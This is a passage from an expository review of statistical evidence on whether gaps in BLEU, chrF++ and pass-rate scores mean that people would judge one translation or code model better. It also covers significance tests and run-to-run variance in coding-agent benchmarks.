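The curve levels off at 88 percent as the gap grows, so it never reaches 90. At a gap of zero, where neither system is ahead, it gives 44 percent instead of the correct 50, so it is unreliable for very small gaps. It also smooths over a good deal of noise. In the unsmoothed data, the figure reached 80 percent at a gap of about 3.5 BLEU points, compared with 2.34 on the curve. With 300 pairs per estimate, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points.

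### Successive versions and unrelated systems

Agreement averaged 77.2 percent, but it depended on how the two systems were related. When one system was an improved version of the other, people agreed with a two-point BLEU gap about 90 percent of the time. When different teams had built the systems, people agreed about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that researchers should never use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

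In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues advised using BLEU to track gradual changes to one system. Two versions of a system usually share most of their wording, so a change in matches with the reference is more likely to come from corrected or new errors. Unrelated systems can differ by two points just because one happens to use the same synonyms as the reference.

The 90 percent is probably too high, because BLEU scores influenced which new versions people rated. According to the 2021 study, Microsoft's developers used BLEU as their main metric and sent a new model to human evaluation if its score had improved. A better model with a lower BLEU score would rarely have got that far, so the data contain few of the cases where BLEU would have been wrong.

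In the 2021 results, among pairs with significantly different human ratings, BLEU had the highest accuracy of all 12 metrics for successive versions, 99.4 percent, but only 90.7 percent for independent systems. COMET's accuracy was about 98 percent for both. Kocmi and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that relying on BLEU had made them reject better models. Another possibility they mention is that the models BLEU selected were easy for any metric to tell apart. Settling the question would require human ratings of the rejected models.

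BLEU's accuracy has also fallen over time. Across gaps of all sizes, it was 73.9 percent for system pairs that people rated from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3 percent for those rated in 2022 and 2023. The other metrics became less accurate too, so the newer systems may have been closer in quality, or the wider range of texts may have been harder to score. The rating method also changed between the two periods.

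Almost none of the systems in the 2024 study were large language models. Mathur and colleagues used competition data that end in 2019, and Lo and colleagues used data that end in 2022. BLEU ranked 77 percent of system pairs correctly in the 2025 competition, which included many language models, but that figure covers gaps of all sizes. Its accuracy may have been much lower for two-point gaps.

### How often do human ratings differ significantly?

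Mathur and colleagues studied systems from the 2019 WMT competition, where annotators rated translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Most systems had between 1,500 and 2,500 ratings. For each of 1,362 pairs of systems, they tested whether the BLEU scores differed significantly and whether the human ratings did.

| BLEU gap | Human ratings |
|---|---|
| Not significant | Significantly different for about half of the pairs |
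| Significant, up to 3 points | Not significantly different for more than half |
| 3 to 5 points | Not significantly different for about a quarter |

Mathur and colleagues add that most published gains are between one and two points, and that people confirmed gaps of this size only about half the time. The pattern was the same when they looked only at neural systems submitted by researchers. If human ratings are the standard, a significant BLEU gap without a significant human difference is a Type I error. (The paper's abstract uses the term this way, but its main text swaps the two types.)

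BLEU had seemed much more reliable because researchers usually judged metrics by their correlation with human ratings across all systems in a competition. Mathur and colleagues show that one or two very bad systems can produce most of that correlation. They identified such outliers by calculating how far each system's human score *s* was from the median:

$$
z=\frac{s-\operatorname{median}(s)}{1.483\cdot\operatorname{median}\left(|s-\operatorname{median}(s)|\right)}
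$$

They removed systems with a *z* above 2.5 or below −2.5. The formula uses medians because an extreme system would shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, which could hide the outlier.

For English to German, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97 across 22 systems but 0.81 without the two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. The worst case was YiSi-2, a metric that doesn't use a reference translation. Its correlation for English to German fell from 0.92 to −0.01, which means it could separate very bad systems from the rest but couldn't rank the rest.

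Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. For Gujarati to English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.83 to 0.97, probably because the outlier's BLEU score had been too high. In either case, a high correlation across a whole competition is little help in judging whether a two-point gap between two decent systems is meaningful.

Lo and colleagues asked how large a BLEU gap must be before a significant difference in human ratings becomes likely. They used WMT data from 2019 to 2022, kept pairs of systems for which people had rated at least 250 of the same sentences, and ran a paired t-test on each pair's human ratings. They then estimated the probability of a significant result at each gap size with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the probability never falls as the gap grows.

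| BLEU gap | Probability of a significant human difference |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 56% |
| 5.0 | 70% |
| 5.5 | 80% |
| 10.0 | 91% |
| 12.9 | 95% |

The probability jumps by ten percentage points between 5.0 and 5.5 because isotonic regression produces steps instead of a smooth curve.

The gap needed for an 80 percent probability also varies with the language. It is 8.0 points for translation into English and for Chinese and Japanese together, 4.5 for Inuktitut, and 3.6 for a group of 12 other languages that includes German, Czech and Bengali. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, even if researchers agreed on how certain they wanted to be.

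For the 2022 data, Lo and colleagues also calculated separate thresholds for different types of text: 10 points for news, 12 for social media, 22 for conversations and 23 for online shopping. All four are well above the overall threshold of 5.5, perhaps because each type of text had fewer ratings, which makes significant differences harder to detect. The threshold also depended on the rating method, and was 12.9 points when experts marked individual errors and their severity.

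### Why 56 and 77 percent don't conflict

For two systems that differ by two BLEU points, Lo and colleagues report a 56 percent chance that human ratings differ significantly. Kocmi and colleagues report a 77.2 percent chance that the average human ratings put the systems in the same order as BLEU. Two systems with nearly equal human ratings usually won't differ significantly, but their averages still have at least an even chance of matching the BLEU order.

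The 2021 Microsoft data show how the two figures fit together. BLEU agreed with people on 88 percent of the pairs with significantly different ratings and, by subtraction, on about 60 percent of the others. Suppose that these rates also hold for two-point gaps and that 56 percent of such pairs have significantly different ratings. The overall agreement is then

$$
0.56\times0.88+0.44\times0.60\approx0.76
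$$

This is very close to 77.2 percent, although the two studies used different systems.

Kocmi and colleagues (2024) object that Lo and colleagues ignored the direction of the difference. Suppose system A scores two BLEU points higher than system B, but people rate B significantly higher. This should count against BLEU, but Kocmi and colleagues say Lo and colleagues would have counted it like any other significant difference.

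Lo and colleagues' description of their method supports the objection. They ran a one-sided test "with the sign of the human score differences known", which suggests they tested whether the system with the higher human ratings was really better, whichever system BLEU favoured. But they also describe the result as the chance that people agree with the metric's ranking to a statistically significant degree, which would depend on which system BLEU favoured, and the paper doesn't resolve this contradiction.

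If the objection is right, people confirm fewer than 56 percent of two-point gaps at a statistically significant level. With the 88 percent agreement from the 2021 data, the share would be about 49 percent.

Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the ratings also doubles the risk of a false positive, so two equally good systems would appear significantly different in 10 percent of evaluations instead of 5. With a two-sided test, the 56 percent would be lower.

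On the other hand, quality may differ more often than these tests detect, because a non-significant result can mean that there were too few ratings. Suppose one system's standardized ratings are 0.1 higher on average, and the differences between the two systems' ratings of the same sentence have a standard deviation of 1. A one-sided test would detect the better system 47 percent of the time with 250 sentences, the minimum that Lo and colleagues accepted, and 94 percent of the time with 1,000. Mathur and colleagues may also have missed real differences, especially since they used an unpaired test for the human ratings.

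Noisy ratings can also lower BLEU's measured pairwise accuracy. Suppose the human averages rank the worse system higher in 10 percent of pairs that are two BLEU points apart, and these errors are independent of BLEU's. If BLEU agrees with the human averages 77 percent of the time, it ranks the better system higher about 84 percent of the time.

Together, the studies suggest that a two-point BLEU gap is moderate evidence that people would rate the higher-scoring system better on average. The gap is fairly strong evidence when comparing two versions of the same system, but almost no evidence when comparing unrelated systems.

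### Thresholds for chrF++

Researchers have proposed similar rules for chrF++, the variant of chrF that also counts words. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on a translation model for about 200 languages, states that human evaluation can often detect a gain of 0.5 chrF++ and can almost always detect a gain of 1.

*No Language Left Behind* is more optimistic about small gains than Kocmi and colleagues (2024). In Kocmi and colleagues' data, people agreed with a chrF gap of 0.54 about 60 percent of the time and with a gap of 1.00 about 70 percent. The two papers' metrics are not identical, and *No Language Left Behind* often compares versions of its own model, which should make small gains more reliable.

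The threshold also doesn't apply to averages over many languages. For example, introducing languages in stages during training raised the average chrF++ score for translation into English by about 1 point across 201 languages. Languages with very little training data gained much more than languages with plenty, so human judges might detect the improvement easily in some languages and not at all in others.

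Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, propose a higher threshold, writing that people typically can't perceive gains below two chrF++ points. They had improved a small version of the model from *No Language Left Behind* with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good output. They chose four languages with gains of different sizes to find out whether people would notice.

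For each language, one bilingual annotator compared the old and new translations of 50 sentences without knowing which was which. The annotator could prefer either translation or call it a tie. A few annotations were missing for Bengali and Polish.

| Language | chrF++ gain | Preferred new | Preferred old | Tie | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% | < 0.001 |
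| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% | 0.90 |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% | 0.75 |

These results are consistent with a two-point threshold, but there are far too few of them to establish one. For Turkish, the annotator had a preference in 42 pairs and would have had to prefer the new model's output in at least 27 of them for the result to be significant. If people preferred its output in 60 percent of such pairs, a test of this size would fail to detect that preference about two times in three. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small to support strong conclusions about small gains.

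The only clear preference was in Traditional Chinese, which is unusual because the original model often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters in its output. The annotator may have noticed fewer wrong characters. If so, we can infer little from this result about how visible a four-point gain is in another language.

For the two-point threshold, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues cite Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015), but this source doesn't seem to support it. *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* is about how to collect reliable human ratings of single sentences and use them to compare metrics. Its abstract mentions no threshold for what people can perceive, and the paper can't have measured one for chrF++, which didn't exist until 2017.

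### What an individual reader sees

The 2026 experiment comes closest to testing what one reader notices, and the Turkish result shows why a score gap is a poor guide to this. The annotator preferred one translation in 84 percent of the pairs, so differences were easy to see, but the preferences were split evenly between the two models. Two systems with the same BLEU score could likewise produce translations that any reader can tell apart.

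A large BLEU gap can also come from differences that readers would barely notice. Marie standardized the punctuation in systems' translations and removed non-printing characters. For one German-French system in the 2022 competition, this raised the BLEU score by 4.9 points, more than twice the supposed threshold, and put it ahead of a rival whose score hadn't changed. On COMET, which is almost unaffected by such changes, the rival was still about 10 points ahead.

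## Does the two-point threshold hold for generated code and code summaries?

The source that code researchers usually cite for the two-point rule is *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021), a study with 226 human annotators.

Roy and colleagues randomly selected 383 Java methods from an existing dataset and used five models to summarize each one. Annotators rated the generated summaries and the original developers' comments for conciseness, fluency and content, and gave each an overall score from 0 to 100. The researchers then checked whether a difference between two models' metric scores corresponded to a difference in their overall human scores.

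They found that gains of less than two points don't guarantee better summaries, whichever metric is used. For gains of two to five points, reliability depends on the metric. The character-based chrF was highly reliable in this range, and so was METEOR, which matches single words and penalizes scattered matches. Corpus-level BLEU was still unreliable.

Roy and colleagues found BLEU unreliable for differences both below and above two points, so a gap of more than two points doesn't mean people will notice it. They also compared average ratings, which don't show what an individual reader notices.

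Test set size probably explains part of the threshold. Evtikhiev and Sokolov report that models less than 1.5 points apart didn't differ significantly on any metric. The formula for translation based on Card and colleagues' data gives a similar BLEU figure of 1.7 points for 383 items, and a lower one for larger test sets.

### How to get 100 models from five

Five models make only ten pairs, which is too few to estimate how often a metric is wrong about gaps of a given size. Testing more models would normally require many more ratings. Roy and colleagues avoided this with synthetic models, which are mixtures of outputs that people have already rated:

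1. Take one real model's summaries of all 383 methods.
2. Replace a fixed share of them with other models' summaries of the same methods that annotators rated higher. The share ranges from 1 percent, or about four summaries, to 30 percent, or about 115.
3. To make a worse model, use lower-rated replacements instead.
4. Calculate the metric scores and the average human score of the mixture from the existing outputs and ratings.

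They added 100 synthetic models to the five real ones, which makes 5,460 possible pairs, and grouped the pairs by the size of the score gap, as Mathur and colleagues had done for translation. BLEU had the highest Type I error rate of the metrics at every gap size.

### From "unreliable below two" to "noticeable above two"

Some later papers cite this study for a claim it doesn't support. Ahmed and Devanbu (2023), in *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)*, gave a language model extra facts about the code it had to summarize, such as the name of the repository and the role of each variable. They tested this on 1,000 functions in each of six programming languages. The average BLEU score rose from 22.7 to 25.3, with gains ranging from 1.84 points for Go to 4.58 for PHP. All six gains were significant in a one-sided Wilcoxon test.

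In their introduction, they describe two BLEU points as a threshold below which BLEU doesn't reliably predict what people prefer, but in the results section they call it "the required threshold for human perception". The gains for all six languages are below five points, a range in which Roy and colleagues found corpus-level BLEU unreliable.

That finding may not apply either, because Ahmed and Devanbu mainly averaged smoothed sentence scores. Shi and colleagues showed that BLEU scores for code summaries depend on the formula, so a threshold in BLEU points means little unless the formula is specified.

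Most of the improvement came from the repository's name and path. For Java, they alone added 2.36 of the 2.54 points gained. They may help the model identify what a function is for, or just help it predict the words the project's developers use. Either would raise BLEU, so the researchers would have needed human ratings to find out whether the summaries were better.

Ahmed and Devanbu also argue that even smaller gains matter if they are repeatable, because small improvements accumulate, as they did over decades of translation research. This argument doesn't depend on a threshold, but it assumes that the gains reflect better quality and not just more matching words.

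*Towards Summarizing Code Snippets Using Pre-Trained Transformers* (2024) stays closer to the evidence. It cites Roy and colleagues for the claim that METEOR is "extremely reliable for differences greater than 2 points", and concludes that people would probably prefer summaries from its model, STUNT, to those from the baselines. This inference is reasonable, but a preferred summary can still be bad. The researchers found that about 41 percent of the generated summaries they checked were not meaningful.

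The paper also reports that STUNT beat an earlier system by 6.9 points on ordinary four-word BLEU, but by only 2.0 points on BLEU-1, which counts single words. The earlier system's summaries weren't available, so the researchers copied its scores from its original paper and couldn't run a paired test comparing the two systems.

Other researchers have described the original finding accurately. For example, Mastropaolo and Di Penta write that METEOR becomes reliable for gaps of more than two points while BLEU doesn't.

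### Score gaps on short Python tasks

Evtikhiev and Sokolov adapted the method to code generation. They started with five models' answers to 472 of the short Python tasks in CoNaLa. Sixteen developers graded the answers from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), averaging 4.5 grades per answer. (The paper's introduction gives the number of developers as 12.) An algorithm combined each answer's grades into one, shown in the table on a scale from 0 to 100. TranX is a system that builds a program as a syntax tree.

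| Model | BLEU | chrF | Developers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX, pretrained | 31.5 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, pretrained and reranked | 33.1 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

All the differences in grades are significant. Codex and the best version of TranX are only 0.1 BLEU points apart, but developers graded Codex almost 20 points higher. Reranking, which picks the best of several candidate programs, raised BLEU by only 1.7 points, but developers graded its output higher too. People can therefore see a clear difference between models less than two BLEU points apart.

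To study more gap sizes, Evtikhiev and Sokolov made 80 synthetic models, because rating that many independent models would have meant grading about 40,000 programs. After removing duplicates, they had 81 models and more than 3,200 pairs. They ran the paired bootstrap on each pair with 1,000 redraws.

Of the 590 pairs with a BLEU gap of less than two points, 398 did not differ significantly in BLEU. The same was true of only 42 of the 774 pairs with a gap of two to five points, and of no pairs with a larger gap. These results don't depend on the developers' grades. They show that researchers need a significance test for BLEU gaps of less than two points and should preferably run one for gaps of up to five.

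The researchers then ran the bootstrap on the grades and compared the results with those for the metrics. For pairs of models with a significant metric gap, the table shows how often the grades either didn't differ significantly or favoured the other model. The last row shows how often the grades differed significantly when the metric scores did not.

| Metric gap | BLEU | chrF | ROUGE-L | CodeBLEU |
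|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 | 15.1% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 | 12.0% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Significant, above 10 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Not significant | 85.5% | 64.7% | 72.0% | 80.9% |

Significant BLEU gaps of less than two points matched developers' judgments 97 percent of the time, compared with only 85 percent for gaps of two to five points. If two points were a threshold for human judgment, mismatches would be frequent below it and rare above it.

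Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommend a gap of at least five points on this dataset for 95 percent certainty that people would agree with the metric. A five-point gap meets that standard for chrF and ROUGE-L but not for BLEU, whose scores contradicted developers' judgments on 12 percent of the pairs with gaps of five to ten points.

They also advise against calling a model better based on a gap of less than two points, even if the gap is significant. The BLEU results don't support this advice, because disagreement was lower for these gaps than for any others except those above ten points.

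### Why the smallest significant gaps agreed with people

The researchers' explanation is that most pairs with small gaps are in the "not significant" row, where disagreement is very high. If they had grouped pairs only by gap, those less than two points apart would have had the highest error rate. A rough calculation for BLEU confirms this. If the 85.5 percent rate applies equally to all non-significant pairs, total disagreement is about 59 percent for gaps below two points and 19 percent for gaps between two and five.

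However, this combines false gains with the many real differences that BLEU missed. A researcher who has a significant gain of 1.5 points wants to know how often such gains are false, and the missed differences don't affect that.

The way the synthetic models were built probably explains more of the pattern. Suppose a synthetic model improves 1 percent of Codex's answers, which is five out of 472. Developers graded every replacement higher than the answer it replaced. The synthetic model therefore has a higher average grade in every bootstrap redraw that contains at least one of the five, and the share of such redraws is

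$$
1-\left(1-\frac{5}{472}\right)^{472}\approx 0.993
$$

The grades therefore differ significantly even though 467 of the 472 answers are identical. BLEU usually can't detect a change to five answers, which is why many pairs like this count as disagreements in the "not significant" row.

A gap of less than two BLEU points can be significant if two models share most of their answers, because the gap then varies little between resamples. Most such pairs are two versions of the same real model. Where their answers differ, one version's have better grades, and any difference BLEU detects will usually favour that version too.

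Larger gaps more often involve two different real models, and BLEU can be badly wrong about which of the two is better. For example, if some of Codex's answers were replaced with worse ones, it could score three BLEU points below the best version of TranX while developers still graded it much higher. Evtikhiev and Sokolov don't report separate results for pairs that share a base model and pairs that don't, so this explanation can't be confirmed from their tables. But it fits the translation results, where a two-point gap was much more reliable for successive versions of a system than for unrelated systems.

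The method also uses the same grades to select the replacement answers and to decide which model is better. If an answer's grade is too high by chance, the synthetic model that contains it will look better than it is, and there are no independent ratings to correct the mistake. The thousands of pairs come from only five sets of answers, so the percentages are much less precise than the number of pairs suggests.

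### Do two points suffice on the Hearthstone data?

The study's other dataset consists of Python classes that describe cards from the game Hearthstone. The result here is more encouraging. According to the abstract, a gap of at least two points is enough to claim that one model is better. Evtikhiev and Sokolov kept this claim in their abstract for a 2023 software engineering conference.

The test set has only 66 cards, and the researchers had just two usable models, NL2Code and GCNN. They left out Codex because it reproduced the reference programs, evidently from its training data. Adding synthetic versions brought the number of models to 29. Four people graded all the programs. Two had played the game for at least three years, and the other two had learned the rules from videos and manuals.

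The table again shows how often developers' grades failed to confirm a significant metric gap.

| Significant gap | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 to 2 | 0% | 0% | 7.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 24.4% | 18.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 4 | 27.3% | 22.9% | no pairs | 0% |

The claim holds for ROUGE-L and chrF, although only eight pairs had a chrF gap above four points. It fails for BLEU, whose scores contradicted the graders' judgments on about a quarter of the pairs with gaps of more than two points. Evtikhiev and Sokolov acknowledge in their results section that BLEU and METEOR did poorly above two points, but their abstract omits this exception.

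Even this result could depend mostly on a single comparison. NL2Code scored 74.5 BLEU and GCNN 69.2, a significant gap of 5.3 points, but their grades of 68.2 and 65.5 didn't differ significantly. A synthetic model that differs from NL2Code in only a few programs will still score about five BLEU points above GCNN, and its grade may still not differ significantly from GCNN's. The same disagreement between BLEU and the graders could therefore recur in dozens of pairs.

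The good results for chrF have a similar weakness. The two real models were only 0.2 chrF points apart, so larger gaps came mainly from replacing programs with ones that had higher or lower grades. The grades were therefore likely to confirm those gaps. Data from a third real model could change the results for either metric.

A given BLEU difference also means something different on this dataset. Most of the classes have nearly the same structure, so any model that has learned the template gets a high score. The classes differ mainly in details such as a card's cost or effect, which take up little of the code but determine whether the card works.

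### A bootstrap test without a threshold

In the master's thesis *Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion* (2021, posted online in 2024), Niyogi used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples on CoNaLa. The criterion was a p-value below 0.05, not a minimum gap in BLEU points.

The thesis compares several models that turn a description into Python code. Its main result is that the best one, based on the language model BART, scored 27.8 BLEU and TranX scored 25.1. Niyogi tested four score gaps for significance, but not this one of 2.7 points. In two of the tests, Niyogi checked whether pretraining on automatically collected examples helped. Both results were significant, with p-values of 0.046 for a model based on RoBERTa, another language model, and 0.038 for the one based on BART.

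These p-values are one-sided because, as in Koehn's method, they are the share of redraws in which the pretrained model lost. The two-sided values would be about 0.09 and 0.08, which are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In each of the other two tests, which compared different types of model, one model won all 10,000 redraws.

The test may also have used a different scoring method from the rest of the thesis. In one comparison, a model that scores 13.3 BLEU elsewhere averages 0.000 across the redraws, when 13.3 would be 0.133 on the test's scale. The other model averages 0.163, close to its reported score of 15.4. Until someone explains this mismatch, the p-values are weak evidence about the reported BLEU scores.

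Differences in scoring could also mean that a threshold from Evtikhiev and Sokolov's study does not apply to Niyogi's 2.7-point lead. Even the weakest of the three TranX versions in their study scored 28.6 BLEU, more than Niyogi's best model, possibly because they combined repeated tasks and scored each answer against all the available references.

Niyogi also counted how many of each model's 500 answers were valid Python. The BART model produced 412 and TranX 206. Valid code can still do the wrong thing, but a user would be more likely to notice this difference in validity than a few extra matching words.

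### Do these results apply to newer models?

Nearly all the models in these studies are several generations old, and newer ones may differ more in style. Ahmed and Devanbu compared three OpenAI models on 500 Java functions. With the same type of prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 16.7 BLEU and the older code-davinci-002 scored 23.9. Ahmed and Devanbu describe GPT-3.5-turbo as verbose and say its comments differ in style from developers' comments. The seven-point gap could therefore come partly from length and wording, and without human ratings it is unclear which model's summaries people would prefer.

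Researchers still report BLEU for newer models, but sometimes base their main claims on other metrics. *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) reports three versions of BLEU, along with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. It uses the high BERTScore values as evidence that the generated summaries are close in meaning to human ones. Roy and colleagues found BERTScore to be a better choice than BLEU for this and among the most reliable metrics.

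The paper also reports that replacing words like "summarisation" in the prompt with words like "description" seems to improve the scores slightly. Roy and colleagues found that no metric they tested was reliable for gaps of less than two points, which is a reason to be careful with small gains like this.

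## How are models compared when the score is a pass rate or a learned metric?

A pass rate is the share of tasks for which a model's program passes the unit tests. It is a plain average, so a difference in pass rates is easier to test for significance than a difference in BLEU. Researchers still need a paired test because the tasks are only a sample.

Suppose models A and B each write one program for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, with these results:

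| | A passes | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| B passes | 90 | 14 |
| B fails | 6 | 54 |

B passes 104 tasks and A passes 96, so B's pass rate is 4.9 percentage points higher (63.4 percent to 58.5).

### McNemar's test

Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two models on items scored right or wrong. Here it uses only the 20 tasks that one model passes and the other fails, because the remaining 144 don't show which model is better.

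The exact version of the test is the sign test, applied to these 20 tasks:

1. If the models are equally good, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of wins.
2. B wins 14 or more tasks in 60,460 of these patterns, and A does so in another 60,460.
3. The two-sided p-value is 120,920/1,048,576, or about 0.12.

B's gain is therefore not significant. A split of 15 to 5 would have been significant (p = 0.04). Even five wins and no losses give p = 0.06, so a gap of fewer than six tasks (3.7 points) on HumanEval can never be significant in this test.

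Many programs use an approximation instead of counting patterns. Card and colleagues give a version that divides the squared difference by the sum, which here is (14 − 6)²/20 = 3.2, corresponding to p = 0.07. A common correction subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which brings the p-value back to 0.12. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 items differ and the corrected formula otherwise. The exact test runs almost instantly at any size, so there is little reason to use anything else.

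The power of the test depends on how often the models disagree. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of five points requires about 370 tasks if the models disagree on 12 percent of them, as A and B do, and about 930 if they disagree on 30 percent.

Readers usually see only the two pass rates and not the disagreements. Wang offers a rule of thumb for this situation, after comparing many pairs of models on many benchmarks. With one answer per task, the standard error of the gap is usually close to that of a single model's score:

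$$
\text{SE of the gap}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

Here *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. For two models that score about 80 percent on it, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a gap must reach about 3.5 points to be significant. On HumanEval, with scores around 60 percent, the threshold is 7.5 points. The rule is too strict for closely related models, because their results differ on fewer tasks than those of most pairs.

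### Several answers per task

Some of the 20 disagreements between A and B may be due to luck, because a model can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web applications, included two runs of the same model under identical conditions. The two runs had different results on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5 percent. A and B disagree on about the same share, although WatchPoint's tasks are quite different from HumanEval's.

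Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how far averaging several answers per task can reduce this noise:

$$
\text{SE of the gap}=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}
$$

1. *K* is the number of answers each model gives to each of the *n* tasks.
2. *σ*² is the variation between one model's answers to the same task, averaged over the tasks. It is large if the model passes many tasks about half of the time.
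3. *ω*² is the variation between tasks. It measures how much B's true advantage over A differs from task to task.

Increasing *K* shrinks the two *σ*² terms but leaves *ω*² unchanged. In Miller's example, the models' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, and the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5. Each *σ*² is then 1/6 and *ω*² is 1/12. (Miller's text has 1/9 for *ω*², apparently because of a slip in subtracting the covariance.) For 164 tasks, this gives the following thresholds:

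| Answers per task | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 4.4 |

Going from one answer to five lowers the threshold by four points, but going beyond ten lowers it by less than one more point. Wang's thresholds for HumanEval with averaging were lower, at 2 to 4 points, because real models tend to fail the same tasks.

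Averaging over several attempts per task sometimes hardly helps. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 36.1 percent of attempts on 60 Python tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 24 to 48 percent. It solved 36.7 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts, so it solved 22 tasks almost every time and the other 38 never. Only more tasks could narrow that interval. On 60 Go tasks, the model passed 15 percent of attempts but solved 25 percent of the tasks at least once, so more attempts per task would help more there.

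McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each task, so it doesn't suit results averaged over several runs. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) ran each task three times under each of two conditions, so every task had a pass rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in each condition. It applied the Wilcoxon test to the differences between these rates. A paired randomization test on the same differences would also work, and would test the average difference directly.

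In either test, each task must count once. If a team treats three answers to each of 164 tasks as 492 independent results, its standard error will be too small. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer every time it attempts a task, so the extra runs add no information, but the calculated standard error still falls by about 42 percent.

### Why a temperature of zero doesn't solve the problem

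A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to make every run give the same answer. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, it always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1. The variance between answers disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging cannot reduce it.

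A lower temperature can also change the score itself. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, on SWE-bench Verified. In one set-up, its pass rate fell from 31.4 percent at the recommended temperature to 20.4 percent at zero.

Runs can differ even at zero temperature, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks. Both *WatchPoint* runs used zero temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two zero-temperature runs of another model on a task from the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

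### How much do coding agents' scores vary between runs?

Small differences like this matter most for agents, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two software set-ups and at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the highest and lowest pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

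The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by up to 4.2 points in 95 percent of cases. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a true improvement of two points with 80 percent power, and 36 runs to detect an improvement of one point.

These numbers are too optimistic for claims about other programming problems, because the calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed.

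Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents respond to ten successive requests to change a web application, repeated its evaluation three times for several commercial models. The grades of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the 0.001 gap between them is too small to show which is better. Fable 5's grades varied by only 0.004. These figures don't include the variation that would come from choosing applications other than the benchmark's 32.

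The computer that runs the agent can affect the pass rate as much as chance does. According to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01). If models A and B ran on different set-ups, a paired test could find a significant gap caused entirely by the set-ups, and repeating the runs would only make that gap more significant.

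A higher average pass rate also doesn't always make a model more useful. Wang gives the example of one model that has a 10 percent chance of solving each question, and another that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model's average is 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for the first. But if users can check answers reliably and try as often as they like, the first model will eventually solve every question.

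Real agents can show similar differences. In the other software set-up, DeepSWE-preview had a pass rate of 34.4 percent. It solved 52.9 percent of tasks in at least one of five tries, but only 15.5 percent in all five. Teams should decide before the test which of these figures matters for their users.

### Tasks from the same source

Questions that share a source, such as a text passage or a software project, provide less information than independent ones, just like sentences from the same document. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take this into account. For the gap between two models, the formula is

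$$
\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}
$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the models' scores on question *i*, *d̄* is the average difference, and *c* runs over the sources. The formula adds up the deviations within each source before squaring them. If one model does unusually well on all the questions about a passage, those deviations have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling and the standard error grows.

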